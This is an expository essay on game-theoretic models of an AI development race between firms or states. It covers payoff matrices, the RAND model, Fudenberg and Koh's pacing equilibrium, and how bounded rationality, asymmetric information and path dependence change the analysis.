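# Bounded rationality, asymmetric information and path dependence in models of AI races

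## What a game-theoretic model of an AI race contains

An AI race is a competition between firms or states to develop advanced AI first, in which a competitor can move faster by sacrificing safety. Much of the research on such races uses game theory, the branch of applied mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest tool is the payoff matrix, a table that gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices in a game they play once. The usual table for an AI race has four cells, because each of two players chooses between racing and restraint.

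Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a single-shot, four-cell table for the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth, yet each country does best by sabotaging the other. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and the LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disagree about whether that is the right table to use. Other critics object to any table of this kind because it omits three things that they think decide the outcome: players reason imperfectly, they do not know each other's capabilities or conduct, and early events change what is possible later.

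### The parts of a model

A model of a race has to specify who plays, what the players can do, what they get, what they know, when they move and how they choose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) specifies all of these. The players are two firms. At each moment a firm picks a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and its capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, until a disaster ends profits for both. Both firms see everything that has happened so far. Time is continuous, so a firm can change its speed at any time. Each firm chooses the plan with the highest expected profit, discounted for delay, given the other firm's plan.

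Modellers differ most over the payoffs, which do much to determine how fierce the race will be. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's payoff is its own capability minus the rival's capability times a rivalry coefficient, or $U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$. If $\psi = 1$, equal progress by both countries leaves their payoffs unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh instead set a firm's profit at $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$, where $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the two firms' capabilities and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so equal progress raises both firms' profits. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the winner of a race that ends safely gets 1 and the loser gets $1 - W$, so the loser gets as much as the winner if $W$ is 0 and nothing if $W$ is 1.

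An AI race differs from an ordinary race for a patent because haste creates danger, and a model needs some rule for the exchange. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a player who races keeps only a fraction $s$ of full safety and gets better odds of winning in return. Suppose the leader would win with probability $P$ if both players paused. If the leader alone races, that probability becomes

$$\frac{P}{P + (1-P)e^{-B}}, \qquad B = \frac{1-s}{\sigma},$$

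where $\sigma$ stands for technological uncertainty. In other words, racing multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{B}$. Take two evenly matched rivals and $s = 0.85$, the value the paper uses. With $\sigma = 0.15$ (a number chosen here for illustration), racing alone lifts a player's chance from 50 to 73 percent. With $\sigma = 1.5$ it lifts the chance to 52.5 percent. The sacrifice of safety is identical, but in the second case it buys next to nothing. The term for this property of a contest is decisiveness: how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

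In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold represents the progress of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. It advances at a fixed speed, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as the gap above the threshold widens. Pacing means developing no faster than safety knowledge advances.

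### Best replies and three classic games

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. A dominant strategy is a best reply to everything the other players might do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses an example from the nuclear arms race. Building weapons costs a country 1. A country that builds them while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each loses the 1 it spent. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first.

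| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. Building is therefore A's dominant strategy, and by symmetry B's too. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because both build and lose 1, although each would have got 0 if both had refrained.

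Game theorists call restraint "cooperation" and its opposite "defection". A player's ranking of the four outcomes determines whether a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and changing that ranking can produce two other famous games.

| Game | Best outcome | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | I defect alone | Both cooperate | Both defect | I cooperate alone |
| Stag Hunt | Both cooperate | I defect alone | Both defect | I cooperate alone |
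| Chicken | I defect alone | Both cooperate | I cooperate alone | Both defect |

In a Stag Hunt, each player wants to cooperate if the other will, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the players' problem is whether to trust each other. In Chicken, each player wants to stand firm if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will stand firm. Mutual defection, where both stand firm, is the worst outcome for both.

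These classifications depend only on the order of the payoffs, not their sizes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma in order to attack it, and they tell readers to put little weight on their numbers beyond the ordering. Sizes do matter when a modeller has to calculate a cell's payoff by weighing a prize against a chance of disaster, because they then determine the order.

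Different parts of an AI race can correspond to different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how language models behave in such games, matches capability races to the Prisoner's Dilemma, brinkmanship to Chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the Stag Hunt. Nuclear weapons also involve more than one game. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, building them is a Prisoner's Dilemma, while using them is, under a few assumptions, a Stag Hunt.

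The length of time a table covers can also change the game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race over many rounds. In each round, unsafe play beats safe play whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. Game theorists call this a Deadlock, a game with no dilemma. But unsafe players also accumulate a risk of disaster. If that risk can climb past about 13 percent, two players who always choose safety expect more from the whole race than two who never do, even though unsafe play still has the higher payoff in each round. A table for the whole race can therefore show a problem that a table for one round does not.

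### What a one-shot table leaves out

Modelling an AI race as a one-shot payoff table requires four assumptions, which usually go unstated. The players are fully rational and always find their best replies. The payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely. The players choose once, at the same time. Earlier events do not affect their choices.

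Each of the critics' three features relaxes an assumption on that list. Bounded rationality relaxes full rationality, and asymmetric information relaxes common knowledge. Path dependence requires a larger change to the model, which must include a sequence of choices and let earlier choices affect what happens later.

**Bounded rationality** is decision-making limited by knowledge, computation or attention, so that players err, use rules of thumb, imitate or learn. The idea goes back to Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, though the phrase came two years later. Simon noted that classical theory requires a player to put a payoff on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, in most versions, know how likely each one is. He saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity, and called their actual efforts "an extremely crude and simplified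 approximation" to the rationality of game theory. He proposed instead that people search for a satisfactory option. A person selling a house sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. A chess player looks for a line that leads to a clearly won position and ignores the rest. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, where sixteen moves allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations, and found that he needed to examine fewer than 100.

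Bounded rationality differs from a lack of information. In chess, for example, both players see the whole board and still blunder. Bounded rationality is difficult to model because players can fall short of full rationality in any number of ways, and the modeller has to specify which.

**Asymmetric information** means that one player knows something relevant that another does not, such as its own capability. If nobody knows how dangerous a new system is, the uncertainty is not asymmetric. The standard treatment is Harsanyi's (1967) *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. One of his examples is a pair of firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on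 in an infinite regress.

Harsanyi ended the regress of beliefs about beliefs with an imaginary lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a "type" for each player, which fixes both its payoffs and what it knows about the other. Each player sees only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery. Ordinary methods can handle the resulting game, and *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (Harsanyi, 1968) showed that any Nash equilibrium of it yields an equilibrium of the original game. In a model of an AI race, the type can be a developer's capability. Rivals must then agree on the odds, which is a strong assumption for a technology that nobody has built before, though Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit a single lottery.

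He also warned against confusing two kinds of ignorance. Incomplete information concerns the rules and payoffs of the game. In an AI race, it means not knowing a rival's type, meaning how capable it is or how much it cares about safety. Imperfect information concerns moves. Economists call it imperfect monitoring when a player cannot observe a rival's conduct, or can observe it only with error. A government might know exactly how good a rival's models are but not whether the rival has stopped training new ones. The two problems require different evidence, though one can lead to the other, since a developer that secretly keeps training will soon have capabilities its rivals don't know about.

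**Path dependence** means that the eventual outcome depends on early events or choices, and not only on the underlying conditions. A model of it needs a state, the facts at a given moment that determine what can happen next, such as each player's capability and the level of safety knowledge. It also needs a state transition, the rule by which present actions turn the current state into the next one. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced this framework, which *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes as the first general model of a dynamic game. *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024) lists its components: states, actions, a payoff for each player that depends on both, a discount on later payoffs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. Each state has its own payoff table, and the players' choices help determine which table they face next.

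A state transition is non-linear when the same effort has different effects in different states. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an advance adds no danger if it stays below the safety threshold, but an advance of the same size that crosses the threshold exposes both firms to disaster. A changing state does not guarantee path dependence, because an early lead has no lasting effect if laggards always catch up.

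The past can also matter through the players' memory. In general, as Farina explains, a strategy may depend on everything the players have done, whereas a stationary strategy depends only on the current state. Suppose two developers are level today, but one of them reached that level by breaking a promise to pause. A player with a stationary strategy treats this rival exactly like one that kept its word, because the capabilities are the same, while a player who remembers the broken promise may retaliate. The past can therefore shape a race between players with no memory, through the capabilities it leaves behind, and it can also shape a game whose payoff table never changes, through grudges and reputations. An equilibrium in stationary strategies that are best replies from every state is called Markov perfect.

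### Four views on how to model the race

Defenders of simple payoff matrices argue that the order of a few payoffs captures the incentive that drives a race, and that more detail mostly obscures it. Theorists such as Fudenberg and Koh keep the rational players but let them act and respond over time, with their actions changing the state of the game. A third group drops the assumption of perfect rationality and uses evolutionary models and laboratory experiments to study players who err, imitate and learn. Designers of role-playing games and simulations put people or language models in the roles of governments and companies and watch what they do, because they think a fixed list of moves and payoffs leaves out too much of what real decision-makers would try.

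## The case for simple payoff matrices

Commentators disagree about which game the AI race is. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, calls military AI a Prisoner's Dilemma for the United States and China, because both would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other. Babic and Wong (2026) think global AI competition is more like a Stag Hunt. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast clearly benefits even a selfish player. To fill in a payoff matrix, people who disagree have to put values on winning, losing and disaster, which lets anyone see which values they disagree about.

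Readers can also check a small model's result by hand. The result is often a threshold, such as the level of danger above which an agreement to pause would be stable. A government may be confident about whether the danger exceeds that threshold even if it is unsure of the exact level.

### An example with four outcomes

The example below does not come from any published model. Two countries each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gains an advantage $a$ at the other's expense, and both face a probability $p_1$ of a disaster in which each loses $L$. If both race, neither gains an advantage, and the probability of disaster is $p_2$. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

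| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | $0,\ 0$ | $-a-p_1L,\ a-p_1L$ |
| **A races** | $a-p_1L,\ -a-p_1L$ | $-p_2L,\ -p_2L$ |

If B pauses, A does better by racing when $p_1 < a/L$, and if B races, A does better by racing when $p_2 - p_1 < a/L$. Only the danger A would add counts in the second case, because B has already created the rest.

Let $a = 10$ and $L = 100$, so the disaster is ten times as bad as the advantage is good. Both thresholds are then 10 percent.

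| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 5 | −15 | −8 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 15% | 18% | −5 | −25 | −18 | Stag Hunt |
| 5% | 20% | 5 | −15 | −20 | Chicken |
| 15% | 30% | −5 | −25 | −30 | None of the three: pausing is dominant |

Each game calls for a different policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries gain by breaking an agreement to pause, so the agreement needs penalties. In the Stag Hunt, neither gains by breaking the agreement, and each mainly needs evidence that the other is complying. In Chicken, a country that convinces its rival that it will race no matter what can expect the rival to back down, which rewards recklessness. In the last row, each country would pause even if the other raced.

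Small changes in the probabilities can turn one game into another. With $p_1$ at 9 percent and $p_2$ at 12 percent, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding two percentage points to each makes it a Stag Hunt. Nobody can estimate these risks that precisely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. The survey question was about AI in general, not about one country racing alone, but the result suggests how widely informed people would disagree over $p_1$. The stakes are also open to dispute. If $L$ is 250 instead of 100, both thresholds fall to 4 percent and the first row becomes a Stag Hunt.

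### The RAND model

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon built the RAND model to give policymakers a neutral way to compare strategies. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that develops it receives $V_1$, and the other receives $V_2$ because it can adopt the technology later. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to develop AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x < 1/2$. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by $c$, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

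Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first by $0.5 - x$, which is worth $(0.5-x)(V_1-V_2)$. If that gain exceeds $c$, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is less than $c$, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. RAND calls this a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a Stag Hunt.

Suppose that $V_1 = 10$, $V_2 = 2$ and $x = 0.25$. The gain from accelerating alone is 2, so the game changes when $c$ passes 2.

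| | Both baseline | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Baseline alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| $c = 3$ | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

However large $c$ becomes, neither country will hold back while the other accelerates, because $c$ is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, a country that joins in improves its odds without adding to the danger. In the terms of the earlier example, RAND has set $p_1$ equal to $p_2$, which leaves only the first two games.

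RAND also analysed a race over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability $p$, and the countries collect an interim return from incremental progress before the next round starts. In the first version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[(0.5-x)(V_1-V_2)-c\Big] < r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{alone}},$$

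where $r_{\text{both}}$ is a country's interim return when both hold back and $r_{\text{alone}}$ is its return when it alone accelerates. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the left side is positive, so restraint is stable only if a country earns more in the meantime by holding back with its rival than by pulling ahead. That is a demanding condition, since better AI systems than a rival's would normally bring in more money.

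In the second version, the countries can respond to each other's earlier moves. Both follow a "grim trigger" strategy, holding back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. A country tempted to cheat has to compare one round's gain with the loss of all later cooperation. For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with $c = 1$ from the table above, a country's interim return might be 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both accelerate, 1.5 if it accelerates alone and 0 if it holds back alone. At these values, restraint is never stable with fixed paces, but the grim trigger makes it stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 50 percent. Above that, the countries can expect too few further rounds for the threat to deter cheating.

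The punishment works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration, as RAND acknowledges. RAND also keeps $p$, the chance of reaching AGI, constant. That chance may rise as research accumulates, and an agreement that was stable for years could then fail near the end, when it mattered most.

Root similarly adds complications to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in stages. Root starts with "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, then adds repeated play and preemptive strikes. Each of these strengthens the incentives to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only after Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Repeated play therefore makes cooperation harder in Root's model, while it can restore cooperation in the other RAND model. The advice to "think of it as a repeated game" is of little use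 unless it specifies what the players gain and lose between rounds.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is a reply to critics who say that a moratorium on superintelligence must run against each state's self-interest. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Two of the model's four variables, the winner's advantage $W$ and technological uncertainty $\sigma$, appeared in the previous section. The third is the capability gap $\Delta$ between the frontrunner and the laggard. If both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$, which is one half when the two are level and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The fourth is $C$, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom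 and Shulman capped this harm at the value of winning, but this model allows it to be larger because extinction might be far worse than victory is good.

Two evenly matched states compete, the winner takes everything ($W = 1$), and uncertainty is low ($\sigma = 0.1$). A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, in which case each state's payoff is $-C$. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82 percent, so it expects $0.82 \times (0.85 - 0.15C)$. The two payoffs are equal when $C$ is about 1.6, and a mutual pause is stable when $C$ is higher.

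A state needs a much stronger reason to pause while its rival races. Its chance of winning drops from 50 to 18 percent, and the overall risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 percent, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing pays in these circumstances only if $C$ exceeds about 8.9. Both thresholds come from general formulas. If $P$ is a player's own chance of winning when both pause, and $B = (1-s)/\sigma$ as before, with $s = 0.85$, then pausing is the best reply to a pause when

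$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P) - 1,$$

and the best reply to a racer when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P) - 1.$$

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these values in the three settings that the paper maps:

| $W$ | $\sigma$ | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $C = 1.6$ | $C = 8.9$ |
| 1 | 0.2 | $C = 0.8$ | $C = 2.2$ |
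| 0.7 | 0.1 | $C = 0.8$ | $C = 5.9$ |

Below the first threshold, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between the two thresholds, the game is a Stag Hunt, called Trust. Above the second threshold is Safe Harmony, where each state pauses whatever the other does. Pausing is more attractive when the prize for winning is smaller, and when uncertainty is greater, because uncertainty weakens the effect of cutting corners.

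A fourth possibility, Subversion, arises when one side is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90 percent of the time if both paused, with $W$ and $\sigma$ as in the first row. Once $C$ is above about 1, the frontrunner pauses regardless of what the laggard does. Racing while the frontrunner pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent, which the laggard considers worth the danger until $C$ reaches about 3.7. Between these two values of $C$, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This case disappears if we treat the two countries as identical.

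These thresholds apply to the cost as governments see it. The paper argues that this perceived cost is rising, citing the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed that year. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning, which is the ratio the model requires. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold "a separate question".

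*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with an even smaller model. Let $q$ be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, $w$ the value of winning and $d$ the size of the loss if control fails. Against a rival that pauses, building pays $(1-q)w - qd$ and pausing pays 0. Building is therefore worthwhile only if

$$q < \frac{w}{w+d}.$$

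If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold probability of doom is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Above the threshold, the game is a Stag Hunt. The essay disputes a claim by the commentator Hunter Ash that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. In this model, the threshold is that high only if doom is no worse than winning is good. One commenter replied that a leader might see it roughly this way if building superintelligence quickly were the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

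The penalty for losing the race does not appear in the formula, because a country whose rival has paused cannot lose. Yet fear of losing is central to Ash's argument and to Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning, quoted in the essay, that any arms-control arrangement would be unstable because breaking out would be too easy. The larger the penalty, the more confident a country must be that its rival will pause. In the Stag Hunt row of the earlier example, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 58 percent likely to do so. If the penalty for being overtaken is 30 instead of 10, the game is still a Stag Hunt, but the required confidence rises to 84 percent. So the essay is right that the race need not be a Prisoner's Dilemma and that an agreement could be stable, but its opponents may still be right that countries would not dare to rely on one. The essay itself describes verification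 and assurance as the hard part.

### A race with many firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, allow more than two players but model a single trade-off. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

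In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so a firm whose rivals are racing may as well try to win. In the worked example's Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries also race even though each expects a payoff of −8.

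Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then put resources into safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. The researchers also find that rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to more caution, and that a public project that puts safety first could have the same effect. A two-player table can't show any of this because the number of competitors is fixed.

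### Does added detail make a model opaque?

The modellers acknowledge most of the limits of their work. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states each choose once between two options, and the cost of catastrophe is fixed regardless of what either state believes. RAND lists the assumptions that both countries have the same payoffs and complete information, move simultaneously, and perceive the risks in the same way.

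*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also includes guesses about dropping some of these assumptions. More players would probably shrink the range in which pausing is rational, while uncertainty about who is ahead would probably widen it. In a race that unfolds over time, a state might pause only until the gain from a little more safety fell below the gain from getting ahead. These effects point in different directions, so there is little reason to treat a figure such as 1.6 as an estimate of the real threshold. The model is a safer guide to the direction of each variable's effect.

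The paper argues against adding the missing features because greater complexity can make a model more opaque and less widely applicable. The point about opacity is plainly true, as a mistake in RAND's appendix illustrates. The appendix describes two ways the model could turn into Chicken, both of which RAND considers unrealistic. One requires the slower country to be more likely to come first and second place to be worth more than first. But this does not produce Chicken, because a country facing an accelerating rival would want second place and would accelerate to get it, whereas in Chicken it would hold back. The mistake does not affect RAND's main results, and a reader can find it with a few lines of algebra. In a simulation with hundreds of parameters, a similar error could go unnoticed for years.

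But some additions barely complicate the model. RAND suggests, among other extensions, letting the danger depend on how many countries accelerate. Suppose each country loses $c_1$ if one accelerates and $c_2$ if both do. A country whose rival accelerates will then accelerate too only if its gain from doing so, $(0.5-x)(V_1-V_2)$, exceeds $c_2 - c_1$. That gain was 2 in the numerical example. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 4$, accelerating alone yields 7, against 6 for mutual restraint, but if the rival accelerates, holding back yields 3 and accelerating yields 2. This change turns RAND's Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, and the calculation is as easy to check as before.

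A four-cell table can also represent countries with different beliefs, provided that each knows what the other believes. Suppose country A thinks the probabilities in the worked example are 15 and 18 percent, while B thinks they are 5 and 8 percent. A would pause if B did, but B races whatever A does, so A's best reply is to race too. One optimistic country is enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid, which a model with shared beliefs cannot show. The mathematics gets harder when neither country knows what the other believes.

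Larger models can also be transparent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides its threshold for racing into parts due to discounting, the hazard that firms impose on one another, and the contest itself, and calculates the size of each. Readers can then see what drives the result, even though the full model is too large to grasp quickly.

Small models can also obscure important assumptions. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models the race as a Stag Hunt at practically every probability of doom above the threshold. That result depends on the assumption, stated in a footnote, that only the winner's AI can cause doom. Its author noted in the comments that if a loser's AI could also cause doom, mutual pausing might be the only equilibrium over the whole upper range of probabilities. Someone who hears only "it's a Stag Hunt" in a policy debate would not know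 this. The opacity objection is therefore a reason to add features one at a time and keep those that change the game or reverse a policy's effect, rather than a reason to stop at a four-cell matrix.

The hardest assumption to relax within a payoff table is that each country chooses only once. In a one-shot game, a country that pauses cannot resume, even if it learns the next day that its rival is still racing. Ash's argument depends on a similar assumption, because he holds that a country could not build its own AI in retaliation once a rival had switched one on. Whether it could respond in time depends on how early it would notice that its rival was racing and how quickly a lead turns into victory, and a one-shot table can't represent either.

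## The case for rational players in a race that unfolds over time

A firm that can change its speed at any moment can slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Theorists who model races this way think the main fault of the four-cell table is that its players can't respond to anything that happens.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace frontier development, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated 24 September, Fudenberg and Koh examine whether profit-maximising firms could do this without government intervention, and find that they could if racing is dangerous enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025 and revised in May, Tan (2026) finds that rational rivals race no matter how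 bad a catastrophe would be. Both papers assume full rationality, so something else must explain their disagreement.

### Threats that a rational player would carry out

Firms in a race over time can threaten each other, and a Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose a firm threatens to race forever if its rival ever speeds up. If the rival believes this and stays slow, the firm never has to carry out its threat, and neither gains by changing its plan. But racing forever might well destroy both firms. In that case, a rational firm would back down if its rival did speed up, and a rational rival would know that.

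Game theorists rule out empty threats with a stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be a best reply to the others' strategies after every possible history of play, including histories that would never occur if everyone kept to the equilibrium. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current state. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) gives a general definition for games in which players can see each other's actions. Under this definition, a strategy may depend only on past events that still affect payoffs.

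A player in a Markov perfect equilibrium may consider plans that rely on memory, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that these give it no advantage against a rival that looks only at the current state. Requiring equilibrium strategies to depend only on the current state is useful because punishments for past conduct can sustain many different outcomes, so it is hard to predict which one will occur. If pacing is a Markov perfect equilibrium, firms can sustain it without punishing past conduct or relying on reputations.

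### The racing and pacing strategies

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as described earlier, the danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above the safety threshold. If $X$ is the threshold, which advances at a constant speed $g$ below 1, that distance is

$$D = \max(A_1, A_2) - X.$$

When $D$ is positive, the hazard rate is $\lambda_0 + \phi(D)$. The constant $\lambda_0$ allows for a jump in danger at the threshold, and $\phi$ allows the danger to grow with $D$. A firm that stops above the threshold remains at risk until safety research catches up, because the systems it has already built are still dangerous.

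A disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to everyone else. Development is free, so a firm slows down only to avoid risk.

The racing strategy is to go at full speed in every state. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead picks its best reply to a racing follower. It may race forever, or it may stop at some point and wait for safety knowledge and its rival to catch up.
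- Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and move at speed $g$ once they reach it. If they start a moderate distance above it, both pause until safety catches up. If they start too far above it, both race.

The pacing strategy includes the last provision because waiting for safety to catch up takes $D/g$ units of time, and the firms risk disaster throughout. Beyond a certain distance, they would rather collect growing profits while they can. The strategy therefore doesn't always lead to pacing, and a joint pause can come too late to be worthwhile for the firms.

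Suppose two firms are pacing along the threshold and one speeds up. The other, now slightly behind, immediately goes to full speed, which keeps the first from building a lead. The first firm can then stop, in which case both wait for safety to catch up, or it can continue and get the payoff from both racing. If the danger is high enough, neither option is better than pacing. The follower speeds up only to close the gap, not to punish a broken promise. This response requires each firm to see the other's progress immediately, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when internal progress stays hidden until deployment.

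### Three levels of danger

A profit stream that starts at 1, grows at rate $x$ and loses value at the discount rate $r$ is worth $1/(r-x)$. Two level firms that pace along the threshold both see their profits grow at rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the effect of a firm's own progress and $\beta$ is the damage done by its rival's. Pacing forever is therefore worth

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

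per unit of current profit. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate $\alpha-\beta$, but a disaster may end them. The hazard changes as the firms pull away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number. The effective hazard, $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$, is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the changing one. Racing forever is then worth

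$$R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda^{\text{eff}}}.$$

Comparing the two formulas gives the lower cutoff. Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when

$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from 1 to $g$.

The upper cutoff comes from a firm that is ahead and faces a rival that will always race. If the leader slows to $g$, its rival's progress still hurts it at the full rate $\beta$, so its profits change at rate $g\alpha - \beta$. Racing is the better reply when

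$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \le (1-g)\alpha.$$

Slowing down costs more in this case because the rival doesn't slow down in return.

| Effective hazard | Is "always race" an equilibrium? | Can firms pace forever in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | No | Yes |

These answers are for Markov perfect equilibria, and the last column is for firms that start level on the threshold. The middle band is $(1-g)\beta$ wide. It exists because rivals' progress harms a firm. If $\beta$ were zero, a firm would lose nothing extra by slowing down alone, and the band would vanish.

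### A case between the cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle band with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 1/2$. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises in proportion to distance, with a slope chosen to make the effective hazard 0.9. Per unit of current profit, pacing together is worth $1/2.5 = 0.4$ and racing together is worth $1/2.9 = 0.3448$. Both firms prefer pacing together, but racing together is also an equilibrium.

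The case of a small leader on the threshold, with a capability of 0.20 against its rival's 0.10, helps explain why racing persists. If the leader slows to half speed while the follower races, the follower closes the gap in 0.2 units of time. This interval carries no risk, and the leader's profit stays flat because its own progress adds 1 to the growth rate while its rival's subtracts 1. After discounting, the interval is worth 0.1504 to the leader.

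If the rival keeps racing, the leader loses its lead in exchange for a short period of safety, then resumes racing from a level position. Racing from there is worth 0.3448 per unit of profit at the time, or 0.1892 after discounting. Together with its earlier earnings, the leader gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start.

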